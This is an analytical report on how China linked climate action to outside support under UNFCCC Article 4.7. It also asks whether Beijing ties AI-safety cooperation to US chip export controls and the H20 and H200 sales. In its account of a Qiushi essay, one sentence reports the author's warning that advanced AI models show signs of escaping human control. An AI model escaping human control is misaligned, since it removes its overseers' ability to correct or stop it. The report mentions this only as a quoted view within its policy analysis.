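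The UNFCCC secretariat sees the falling rate of transfer as a sign of success, arguing that early projects brought in technology and built skills, which let later ones rely on local suppliers. That probably happened in some cases. But the rate would also have fallen if Chinese companies had learned entirely outside the CDM, and the secretariat says that similar technology was reaching host countries through other channels.

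Critics can argue that the CDM paid for equipment China would have bought or built anyway. This is a serious objection for wind and hydro, where the doubts about additionality described above are greatest. If Beijing would have had a wind farm built without credits, the turbines would have come from the same factories under the same licences. Researchers cannot easily test this by comparing CDM wind farms with others, because nearly all new Chinese wind farms applied for credits.

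For industrial gases, the objection is much weaker, because the credits very probably did bring the equipment to China. But Chinese factories learned little of wider use from it. In *Reforming the Clean Development Mechanism to accelerate Technology Transfer*, de Sépibus (2009) criticises the CDM for mainly promoting "end-of-pipe" technology, which deals with pollution after a factory has produced it. An incinerator for waste gas does not help its owner make better refrigerants, and few other factories need one.

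The CDM probably sped up learning in wind power somewhat by enlarging the market, but it did not start it. Its clearest success in technology transfer was gas-destruction equipment, which mattered much less to Chinese industry than wind power did.

### What China got from its own rules

Treaty clauses gave China little control over what foreign companies shared. The CDM had no specific mandate on technology. China's own CDM rules required only that projects "should promote" the transfer of environmentally sound technology, and the government approved many projects that brought in no new technology.

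Foreign technology usually arrived because a company wanted to sell it, but exporting countries also appear to have had an interest in the credits. In the secretariat's sample of 231 projects, 91 per cent of the credits that went to Denmark came from projects using Danish technology, and 37 per cent of those that went to Japan came from projects using Japanese technology. The secretariat did not know whether contracts had linked the sales to the credits.

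China had more success when it bargained with access to its market. The local-content rule set a percentage that manufacturers had to meet to get the government's wind contracts, whereas Article 4.5 of the climate convention sets no such threshold. The rule brought factories and orders for parts to China, and licences gave Chinese companies designs to work from. European companies had commercial reasons to agree, even though some were helping future competitors.

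China could also choose among suppliers. Companies in at least nine countries provided wind technology to CDM projects, and the largest source, Germany, accounted for about a third of the projects with a known supplier. A Chinese manufacturer that could not get a licence from one company could try another. American export controls are meant to remove that option for advanced chips.

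## Did China's own climate pledges depend on outside help?

China's climate pledges did not depend on outside help. The government cited Article 4.7 when it reported its first targets to the UN in January 2010, but it did not name any money or technology it needed first. The pledges it filed under the Paris Agreement in 2015, 2021 and 2025 do not make any target conditional on aid. Over the same period, it kept asking rich countries to support developing countries as a group.

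### How the wording on support loosened

In December 2007, governments met in Bali to plan climate action for the years after 2012. The UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan* (2007) set up negotiations over emission cuts by developing countries "supported and enabled by technology, financing and capacity-building". This wording left open how to treat cuts that a country paid for itself.

That gap caused trouble at the Copenhagen conference two years later, where rich countries wanted outside checks on what developing countries did. Zhao, Tian and Wei (2010), journalists for Chinese state media, reported that developing countries claimed the right to act voluntarily, without such checks.

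Under the compromise in the Copenhagen Accord, actions supported by foreign donors would face international verification, while a country could verify its self-funded actions at home and then discuss the results with foreign experts. Leaders of about 26 countries negotiated the Accord, and the full conference only took note of it, but the Cancún Agreements of 2010 formally adopted this distinction. They also created a registry where developing countries could list actions that needed funding.

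Governments that could afford to act therefore had a reason to refuse help. If Beijing had accepted grants for a national wind power programme, it would have had to let foreigners verify the programme. Inspectors already visited Chinese CDM projects, but they checked individual plants rather than national policy.

By the Warsaw conference of 2013, governments had come to treat support as a way to get more action. In a decision published by the UNFCCC, they resolved to speed up the delivery of finance and technology, "recognizing that such implementation will enhance ambition" before 2020. Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement, described above, has the same logic. Under the Bali wording, a country that received no support could argue that it had promised nothing, but it cannot argue this under the Paris wording.

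### What China wrote in January 2010

Chinese officials treated Article 4.7 as a general principle before Copenhagen. A policy text published in Beijing Review (2008) repeats the clause almost word for word, as a statement about developing countries. The same passage describes China as tackling climate change "in accordance with its national sustainable development strategy", a plan Beijing controlled.

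China linked Article 4.7 most closely to its own targets in a letter of 28 January 2010 from Su Wei, its chief climate negotiator, to the UNFCCC secretariat. In the main passage, quoted in Raman's *China and India inform UNFCCC on mitigation actions* (2010), Su described China's plans as "autonomous domestic mitigation actions" that were "voluntary in nature". He added that China would implement them in line with the convention, "in particular Article 4, paragraph 7".

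Article 4.7 concerns developing countries' "commitments under the Convention", and Su had just described the actions as voluntary, though a strict reader could still take the last words as a condition. He also cited Article 12.4, which allows developing countries to propose projects for funding and estimate the incremental cost. But he proposed no projects and gave no costs, so a donor who wanted to satisfy such a condition would not have known what to pay for.

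Letters that Premier Wen Jiabao sent the next day make the distinction clearer. Wen promised that China would "take active steps to meet the targets" it had set for itself, according to Chee's *Chinese PM reaffirms primacy of UN for climate negotiations* (2010). He also took a negotiating position for developing countries as a group: he wanted the next climate conference to identify what they would do "on the basis of finance, technology and capacity-building support from developed countries".

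Slides that the Chinese government (2010) prepared for UN talks in Bangkok are less clear about whether China's own actions depended on support. One slide describes developing countries' actions as "contingent on" support. Another describes China's own actions as voluntary and cites Article 4.7 again. China counts itself as a developing country, so the audience could reasonably have wondered whether the condition applied to China too.

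Liu Zhenmin, a senior Chinese delegate, was blunter at Cancún that December. After Reuters reported that China might let the UN include its target in a binding resolution, he replied that the pledge was "autonomous" and "not negotiable", according to *No changes for China's position on emissions* (Li and Li, 2010). His answer also ruled out offering the pledge in return for payment, which would have required negotiation.

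### Three pledges under the Paris Agreement

China's Paris pledges are set out in three documents: the National Development and Reform Commission's *强化应对气候变化行动* (2015), and the Chinese government's *China's Achievements, New Goals and New Measures for Nationally Determined Contributions* (filed in October 2021) and *China's 2035 National Determined Contributions* (2025). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) quotes the relevant parts of the last one.

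| Document | On China's own action | On help from developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 letter | "Voluntary in nature" | Cites Article 4.7 |
| 2015 pledge | "Nationally determined" | Urges them to provide finance, technology and capacity building to developing countries |
| 2021 pledge | "Not at others' request but on China's own initiative" | Wants them to "step up efforts to support developing countries" |
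| 2025 pledge | Needs an international environment "conducive to advancing climate action" | Calls on them to "fulfil their obligations" on finance |

The official Chinese text of the 2015 pledge calls the targets *zizhu*, meaning that China decides on them for itself. It does not mention Article 4.7. Its section on money lists the state budget, tax breaks, green loans and private investment, all of which Beijing could arrange at home.

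The condition appears in a separate part of the document, where the Chinese government set out what it wanted from the Paris conference. It wanted developing countries' actions to be "supported and enabled by" help from developed countries, as in the Bali plan. That help would start at $100 billion a year in 2020, grow every year and come mainly from public funds. Governments left the Bali phrase out of the Paris Agreement's article on emissions. China still joined the agreement in September 2016 and kept its targets, which is good evidence that the targets had never depended on the support it demanded.

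The 2025 pledge comes closest to stating a new condition. In *Honoring Commitments with Concrete Actions and Jointly Writing a New Chapter* (2025), Xi told a UN summit that meeting the targets required both hard work by China and "a supportive and open international environment". He seems to have meant trade more than aid. He also asked in the speech for the free flow of green products, and the pledge criticises trade barriers. China makes much of the world's clean energy equipment and needs foreign customers for it.

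Even this condition is weak. Xi did not say how to judge whether the environment was open, and he immediately expressed "resolve and confidence" that China would deliver. According to the pledge, China's climate efforts "will not slow". In *2035 NDC* (2025), Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' targets, classes both the 2030 and 2035 targets as unconditional.

### Countries that did attach a condition

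India began from the same position as China. Its letter of 30 January 2010 cited the same articles of the convention and added that its actions would "not have a legally binding character". But in its 2015 Paris pledge, India attached a condition to its clean electricity target, which it would meet "with the help of transfer of technology and low cost international finance". Its target for emissions per unit of GDP had no such condition. India estimated that its climate plans would cost at least $2.5 trillion in total by 2030. It kept the condition when it updated the pledge in 2022.

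Most developing countries did something similar. In *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020) analysed 168 pledges as of June 2019 and found that 136, about four in five, depended at least partly on finance, technology transfer or capacity building. The count predates the 2025 round of pledges.

Many of these countries did not define their conditions well. The researchers' summary, Climate Policy's *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (2019), recommends that countries provide credible cost estimates and detailed investment plans. Donors could then see what a given sum would buy. In 2018, governments adopted guidance for national pledges that did not deal with conditions, missing a chance to require these estimates and plans.

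The pledges also called for far more money than donors had offered. The entire $100 billion a year from developed countries would have covered only about 23 per cent of the cost of the partly conditional pledges, which implies a total of roughly $435 billion a year. By the OECD's count, developed countries first reached $100 billion in 2022, two years late.

Existing aid also did not match the requests in the pledges. The least developed countries and small island states were more likely than others to make conditional pledges, and the Paris Agreement gives them priority for support. But Pauw and colleagues found that donors would have to shift their spending significantly to meet the requests, especially on adaptation.

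Such conditions can help a poor country show how much more it could do with money. They can also leave the extra cuts undone while both sides wait. China avoided that delay, but it never told donors what it would do in return for more help. Its unconditional targets were also cautious. Climate Action Tracker finds that China has generally set targets it could largely meet under existing policies.

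Some climate pledges are conditional on other countries' efforts rather than on aid. In 2010 the European Union offered to raise its 2020 target from a 20 to a 30 per cent cut in emissions if other countries also acted, but the target stayed at 20 per cent.

### Why keep a condition that China did not use?

One explanation is solidarity with the Group of 77. China's demands for money in 2015 and 2021 were mostly on behalf of developing countries in general, many of which needed it much more than China did, and Beijing lost nothing by repeating a principle that its partners cared about. But according to Zhao and colleagues, the group's small island states wanted high targets at Copenhagen for emerging economies as well as for rich countries. China was protecting its own interests against those of some of the group's most vulnerable members when it opposed binding targets.

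The 2010 documents make more sense as insurance against binding duties. Energia.gr's January 2010 news report *China Insists That Its Steps on Climate Be Voluntary* described how China, India, Brazil and South Africa chose the word "voluntary" to stress that only developed countries should have binding responsibilities. China had also promised only to "endeavor to" meet its targets, according to the World Resources Institute. If another government later treated those targets as obligations, Beijing could point out that it had called them voluntary and that Article 4.7 made even real commitments depend on support.

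If this was the purpose, China should have cited the clause when it risked new obligations and otherwise left it out, which is roughly what it did. At Warsaw in 2013, governments agreed to prepare their Paris pledges "without prejudice to the legal nature" of those contributions, so China had less need of the clause when it filed its pledge in 2015. It relied on Article 4.7 again in 2024, when the International Court of Justice was about to rule on what states must do about the climate.

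China's declining need for help explains why it could act without aid, but not why it kept the clause. By the 2010s China was giving climate aid as well as receiving it. Climate Action Tracker cites a World Resources Institute estimate that China provided and mobilised an average of $4.5 billion a year for other developing countries between 2013 and 2022. China's own figure is a total of about $24.5 billion for 2016 to 2024. In its 2015 pledge, China also promised to control HFC-23 emissions by 2020 without asking for foreign funding, although a Chinese official had warned in 2011 that factories would stop burning the gas if they lost their carbon credits.

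The timing does not fit perfectly, however, because China already called its actions voluntary in 2010, when CDM credits were bringing in large sums, including money for wind farms. China may also have had a fair claim to help. Climate Action Tracker considers that some foreign support for China could be compatible with the Paris Agreement's fairness principles, though its methods do not give a definite amount.

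China probably kept the clause mainly as insurance and didn't wait for money mainly because its need for help was declining. Solidarity with poorer countries made the position easier to maintain, because China could present a legal defence that served its own interests as a demand on their behalf.

### When the donor leaves

Promised support is worth less if the donor may withdraw it, and the United States has changed course on climate agreements several times. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined it in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, a year after President Trump began the second withdrawal. That same month he also ordered the country to leave the climate convention itself, which takes at least a year after the country gives notice.

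American money followed the same pattern. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $4 billion in outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN climate fund, and in January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave the fund. The administration also pulled out of the $20 billion partnership to help Indonesia move away from coal. Other donors remained, so Indonesia did not lose the whole sum, but its conditional pledge depended on such support. Devpolicy's *Conditions (and risks) attached*, by the researchers who counted the conditional pledges, had warned about this in 2019, citing the first Trump administration's cuts in climate finance and its plan to leave the Paris Agreement.

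A withdrawal from the convention also makes Article 4.7 less useful to developing countries, because the clause ties their performance to how far "developed country Parties" carry out their commitments. Once the United States is no longer a party, it has no duty to pay under Article 4.3, so its failure to pay cannot count as a breach. A country that receives less money as a result could still say that it lacks the means to act, but it could accuse only the remaining donors of breaking a commitment.

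China lost little aid through these decisions because its pledges did not rely on any, but the decisions may still have affected how much it promised. The think tank E3G told Carbon Brief that the American retreat and tensions with the West had probably reinforced Beijing's preference for conservative targets in 2025. Li Shuo of the Asia Society, a New York-based institute, cited weakening global climate efforts and China's slower economy as causes of the conservative targets. Beijing's ambition may have depended more on other large emitters' climate action than on their funding.

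The withdrawals also gave Chinese commentators an easy argument. In *China Steps Up to Fight Climate Change* (2025), Chen described the United States as "overpromising and underdelivering". Chen works at a research institute under China's foreign ministry and is not a neutral observer, but the cancelled pledges support the charge.

A government negotiating for help can allow for this risk. Suppose the United States offers $1 billion a year for eight years, and there is an even chance that a new president will stop the payments after four. The offer is worth about $6 billion on average rather than $8 billion. If the recipient must close its coal plants in the first year, it also risks closing them all for half the money. It would do better to ask for more of the money at the start, as in China's HCFC agreement with the Multilateral Fund.

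## Has Beijing tied cooperation on AI to access to technology?

On the public record, Beijing has not made cooperation on AI depend on access to technology. Chinese officials have complained about American export controls for years, and in August 2025 they reportedly asked Washington to ease those on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of a trade deal. But they agreed to talk about AI risks without any reported concession on chips, even when Washington had just tightened its rules. The closest thing to a condition came in November 2026, when an author in a Communist Party journal blamed export controls for stalled cooperation on AI but did not offer anything in return for lifting them.

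### When does a complaint become a condition?

Chinese statements about chips can sound alike but commit Beijing to very different things. "Your export controls are unfair" would be a complaint. "Lift the ban on memory chips" would be a request, because it names something the other side should change. "We will let inspectors into our data centres once you lift the ban" would be a condition, because it also promises something in return. Article 4.7 of the climate convention contains both a request and a promise, though both are vague.

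Governments often bargain in private and leave things out of the summaries they publish afterwards. The public record therefore shows what Beijing was willing to be seen asking for, and it could omit an offer that a Chinese negotiator made privately.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping arranged the first talks on AI between their governments, which mid-level officials held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the discussion constructive and acknowledged that AI poses risks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions, according to Keaten and Chan.

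China complained about the export controls at Geneva, but it discussed AI risks at the same meeting without making the discussion depend on any change to them. The meeting was a poor test of whether China would ask for something in return, because there was so little to bargain over. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, notes in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that neither government expected tangible results. He also predicted that export controls would remain a sore point in later talks.

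The request came 15 months later, when Chinese officials told experts in Washington that they wanted the Trump administration to relax its controls on HBM, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). The officials worried that the controls were holding back AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, according to Free Malaysia Today's version of the story (2025). One insider told the *Financial Times* that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", China's leading chip manufacturer.

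China did want an exchange this time, but it was about trade. The two governments were two days from a deadline for a trade deal, and Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) suggests that Trump's hope for a summit with Xi gave him a reason to consider the request. Huawei could put imported HBM into chips of its own design, so the relief China sought on memory would have helped it to make AI chips as well as to buy them.

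The report is limited as evidence because it relied on unnamed sources and because the officials had spoken to outside experts, possibly to test reactions to the idea without making a formal demand.

By May 2026 chip controls had apparently dropped off the agenda. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls". The consultancy Trivium China, in *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), concluded that Beijing no longer saw relief from the controls as a top priority. It argues that the controls help Beijing by forcing Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and that officials can tolerate them unless Washington suddenly makes them much stricter. By then China was itself restricting imports of American chips. Greer had some reason to play the subject down, since many in Washington oppose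 any concession on chips, but Beijing could easily have contradicted him.

The September summit in Washington produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel described above. The two governments also extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to work on crisis communication between their armed forces, and China promised to buy American coal. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) lists these results and others, but no change to chip controls.

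Xi seemed keener than Trump to set boundaries on AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must remain "always under human control", while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". It was an odd time for Xi to volunteer cooperation on safety if Beijing wanted something in return for it. But China had not agreed to much. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other.

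Beijing can use access as leverage. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and Washington was still asking for normal supplies at the September summit. No one has reported that China has similarly tied its cooperation on AI safety to access to chips.

The closest test of such a link was the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department had tightened its controls three days earlier, which gave Xi an obvious reason to withhold agreement on AI, but he and Trump still agreed on "minimum guardrails" and on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Bessent told an American broadcaster that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement, according to AsiaOne. That account comes from the American side, and neither commitment requires much of either country. BigGo Finance adds that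 the presidents discussed superintelligence without discussing what the term meant.

| Occasion | What China reportedly said about access | Type of statement | Was access the price of AI cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Protested American "restrictions and pressure" | Complaint | No, the two sides discussed AI risks anyway |
| Trade talks, August 2025 | Wanted controls on HBM relaxed | Request | No, the request was part of a trade deal |
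| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing, according to Greer | None | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | No demand reported | None reported | No, China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No demand reported | None reported | No, Xi agreed to guardrails days after new American controls |

### What China's own documents ask for

China set out its general position in October 2023, when it launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. In the text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It calls for open-source sharing and objects to disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". State media immediately linked the initiative to chips. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance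 Initiative* (2023) contrasted it with an American "blockade".

The initiative is written on behalf of every country, but its passages on social systems and supply chains fit China's own situation especially well. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* observes that Beijing borrowed British and American language about testing models and managing risk, while using the initiative to protect its own access to AI. Two years later, China (2025) submitted the document again to a UN commission on science and technology.

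The Chinese hosts of the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a longer action plan in July 2025, available in translation as Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its thirteen points include calls to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers", build computing infrastructure and help poorer countries use AI. Under the plan, countries that lead in AI should support developing ones through measures such as joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. China is one of the leading countries, so this applies to China as well as the United States.

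The plan also calls for the "open flow of non-sensitive technical resources". This request is cautious, because Washington restricts advanced chips on the grounds that they are sensitive, and the plan does not dispute a government's right to make that judgement. A separate point on safety covers risk testing, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. The plan does not make this work conditional on the removal of technical barriers.

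Xi himself gave the most authoritative statement in July 2026, when he opened the next year's conference. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he urged countries to prevent abuse of AI and keep it under human control. He then asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He was surely referring to American controls, though he did not mention chips or name the United States. He asked for more help for developing countries, to avoid "new historical injustice in AI", and announced what China would provide.

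Xi discussed safety and export controls in the same passage but did not make one depend on the other. He may also have had his own reasons for wanting to cooperate on safety. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the speech Xi's first known warning about losing control of AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders took these dangers more seriously as their country's models approached the frontier. Arcesati is less sure that they share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

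The strongest statement on export controls came four months later in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (2026) accuses "individual countries" of treating too much of AI as a security matter and repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls. Qing Yuan argues that this has reduced trust between the great powers and made it hard for them to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

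Qing Yuan goes beyond the usual complaint by saying what harm the controls have done. An American reader could easily infer that lifting them would make joint risk assessment possible. But the author does not promise this, say which controls would have to go, or offer a limit on Chinese AI. The essay instead recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and using those projects to build trust, because the great powers are unlikely to agree on everything soon.

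The essay calls for computing power only for others, proposing that developing countries receive compute, training and simple applications. It cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. It also warns that advanced models show signs of escaping human control and could one day threaten human survival. An author who believes this would have a reason to want cooperation on safety regardless of access to chips.

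The essay matters because of where it appeared, but it is not a negotiating position. Three days after it was published, Trump and Xi reached their agreement on military AI, one of the subjects on which the author had said progress was hard. The agreement was only in principle, well short of the arms controls the author may have had in mind, but American export controls had not prevented it.

Chinese academics have raised similar objections. An article in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns against turning AI governance into "an instrument for technological containment". In an academic initiative reported by Xinhua Silk Road, scholars "strictly oppose technological hegemony" and exclusive groups of countries. Liang Zheng, who directs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, points to widening gaps between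 countries' capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*. These scholars object to exclusion in general, but they do not say here what China would want in return for accepting a compute limit or a pause.

### An organisation for countries that need AI

China can also pursue these aims through a new international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had joined by the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General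 António Guterres attended the ceremony and later called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has examined the agreement article by article. Its purposes are to:

- develop AI that is centred on people and available to everyone
- expand cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment
- narrow the gap between countries by making AI technology and services easier to obtain
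- address AI's risks together

The organisation is supposed to match countries that need AI products with suppliers, help members build skills, coordinate technical standards and encourage joint work on open-source technology. It deals only with civilian AI, so an agreement on military AI like the one in Shenzhen would fall outside its remit.

The organisation's main bodies are a Council of all members, which meets once a year to make decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the organisation may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments. The agreement enters into force after only three countries ratify it, so Magliveras warns that the organisation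 could begin work with hardly any members.

The agreement gives members goals to pursue together but, in Magliveras's account, does not require anyone to supply a set amount of compute, number of models or number of training places. That makes it more like Article 4.5 of the climate convention than the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund.

The specific promises came from Xi, who said China would offer developing countries a total of 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, or about 1,000 a year. It would also set up AI centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026), a summary of the Chinese government's action plan of the same day, lists "inclusive access to AI computing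 power" as one of eight initiatives but gives no quantity. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes the plan as the new organisation's to-do list, although the plan never names the organisation.

### China as the donor

China mostly asked for support in the climate talks, but in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) it offers support to others. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 signatories, most of them from Asia and Africa, and notes that most have limited AI capabilities. The United States is not among them, nor are South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the memory and chipmaking equipment that China lacks. With its present members, WAICO therefore cannot give China access to the technology it is short of.

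The arrangement also suits China's commercial interests. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that it could steer developing countries towards Chinese AI, since many of them cannot afford the best American models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a large part of the attraction. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that Beijing wants such models to become the world's default, even though Chinese companies make little profit from giving them away.

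It's unclear how generous China will be. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, sees the organisation so far mainly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-source models, either for safety or to stop know-how from leaking abroad. If it does, China will be imposing its own technology controls while objecting to Washington's.

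China's offers of computing power to poorer countries weaken an argument it used over climate. It will find it harder to say that it cannot limit its own AI without outside help. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina finds China's claim to belong to the developing world increasingly strained. China could still argue from fairness, as it does in its 2023 initiative, because a country does not have to be poor to claim an equal right to develop AI.

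The organisation might help Beijing make that argument. Blablová expects it to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the United Nations, much as the Group of 77 did in the climate talks. If the UN negotiated a limit on compute, China could ask for access to chips and models on behalf of all these countries and benefit from the same clause itself.

### Is Beijing holding a condition in reserve?

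The case that Beijing has tied cooperation to access starts with its main statements on AI governance since 2023, in which it has consistently objected to restrictions on technology, usually while promising to cooperate on safety. Qing Yuan has argued that export controls destroy the trust that joint risk assessment requires, which would connect the objections to the promises. The memory request showed that Chinese officials knew which item they wanted most and were willing to bargain for it.

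China has also had little reason to state a condition yet, because nobody has asked it to give up anything valuable. An emergency hotline costs almost nothing, but a ceiling on compute could cost Chinese companies a great deal. China might well demand compensation for the ceiling even if it had said little about compensation for the hotline. It treated Article 4.7 similarly, citing it mainly when it faced the prospect of new climate duties.

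But the record also fits a simpler explanation, that Beijing resents the controls but has no exchange in mind. None of the Chinese texts described above contains an offer to cooperate on AI in return for access to technology. Xi kept cooperating on AI after the controls became stricter. The request for memory was made in trade talks, and chips were not part of the Beijing summit nine months later. If Trivium China is right that the controls help China's push for self-reliance, Beijing may not want them lifted badly enough to accept limits on its AI in return.

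The second account fits China's behavior so far better than the first. It explains why Xi accepted new American controls and new AI talks in the same week, which is hard to reconcile with cooperation being conditional on access. It is much less useful for predicting how he would respond to a proposed compute limit, because none of the cooperation on record has required China to give up much.

Beijing could also raise chips in the trade talks, as it has before. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their tariff cuts were still unfinished. A Chinese request there for memory or chipmaking tools would show that Beijing still wanted American technology. The request would be a condition on AI cooperation only if Beijing also said what it would do about AI in return.

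## What do the H20 and H200 sales show about chips as something to trade?

The H20 and H200 sales show that Beijing values a licence to buy American chips much less than Chinese AI companies do. Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 in July 2025 and allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December, and both times Chinese officials held their own companies back from buying. Nvidia eventually sold about $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Beijing preferred a steady supply that it controlled to a product that Washington could cut off again.

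### The H20, barred and allowed again

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export rules. In 2024 it sold hundreds of thousands of the chips in China for $12 billion to $15 billion, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Demand rose further in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models almost as good as the best American ones. The models ran well on the H20, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more. In April the US Commerce Department barred the chip, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion.

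The department reversed itself in July. Trump defended the decision in August by calling the H20 "obsolete", and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By the end of that month the government had not put the 15 per cent share into a regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the two governments settled their differences.

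By then Beijing had reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy the chip. Axios' *Nvidia revenue soars, but China chip sales screech to a halt* (2025) attributes this to concern about its security and annoyance at its reduced specifications. Nvidia later stopped making it. Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, had told investors in August that China could be a $50 billion market that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there. In September, after another report of Chinese resistance, he said that he was disappointed but that the US and Chinese governments had "larger agendas to work out", according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025).

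### What Washington approved and what arrived

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the raw processing power of the H20. Under the terms described in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, sellers had to check their customers to prevent military use, and the US government would collect 25 per cent of the price.

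It collects that money as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States before going on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route, but some commentators still regard the arrangement as an illegal charge for a licence.

Accounts of China's response differ partly because they describe different months. By late February 2026, China had approved some imports with conditions, but no chips had shipped because American security reviews were continuing and China had not finished its import rules. By mid-May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had still not sold them any H200s. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy because they wanted to develop their own chips.

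Deliveries began in the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress on 14 July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) carried a report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland.

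Chinese regulators said the companies could ship those chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A company could therefore own its full allowance and be unable to use most of it.

| Date in 2026 | Washington's position | Beijing's position | H200s delivered |
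|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Sales allowed, security reviews under way | Some imports approved with conditions | None |
| Mid-May | Sales approved to ten companies | Companies not allowed to buy | None |
| Mid-July | More buyers licensed | Imports still under scrutiny | A "very small quantity" |
| August | Up to 100,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent | Small batches admitted, the rest to stay off the mainland | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent |
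| Early November | H200 sales still allowed under licence | No approval for large-scale imports | About 10,000 each to several large companies |

The July entries draw on *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, disclosed the $2.4 billion in sales on 17 November and said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, with no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales were only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. Kress did not explain the halt. Beijing's restrictions are an obvious possible cause, but the scandal behind Huang's resignation the week before had also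 made sales to China politically awkward in Washington.

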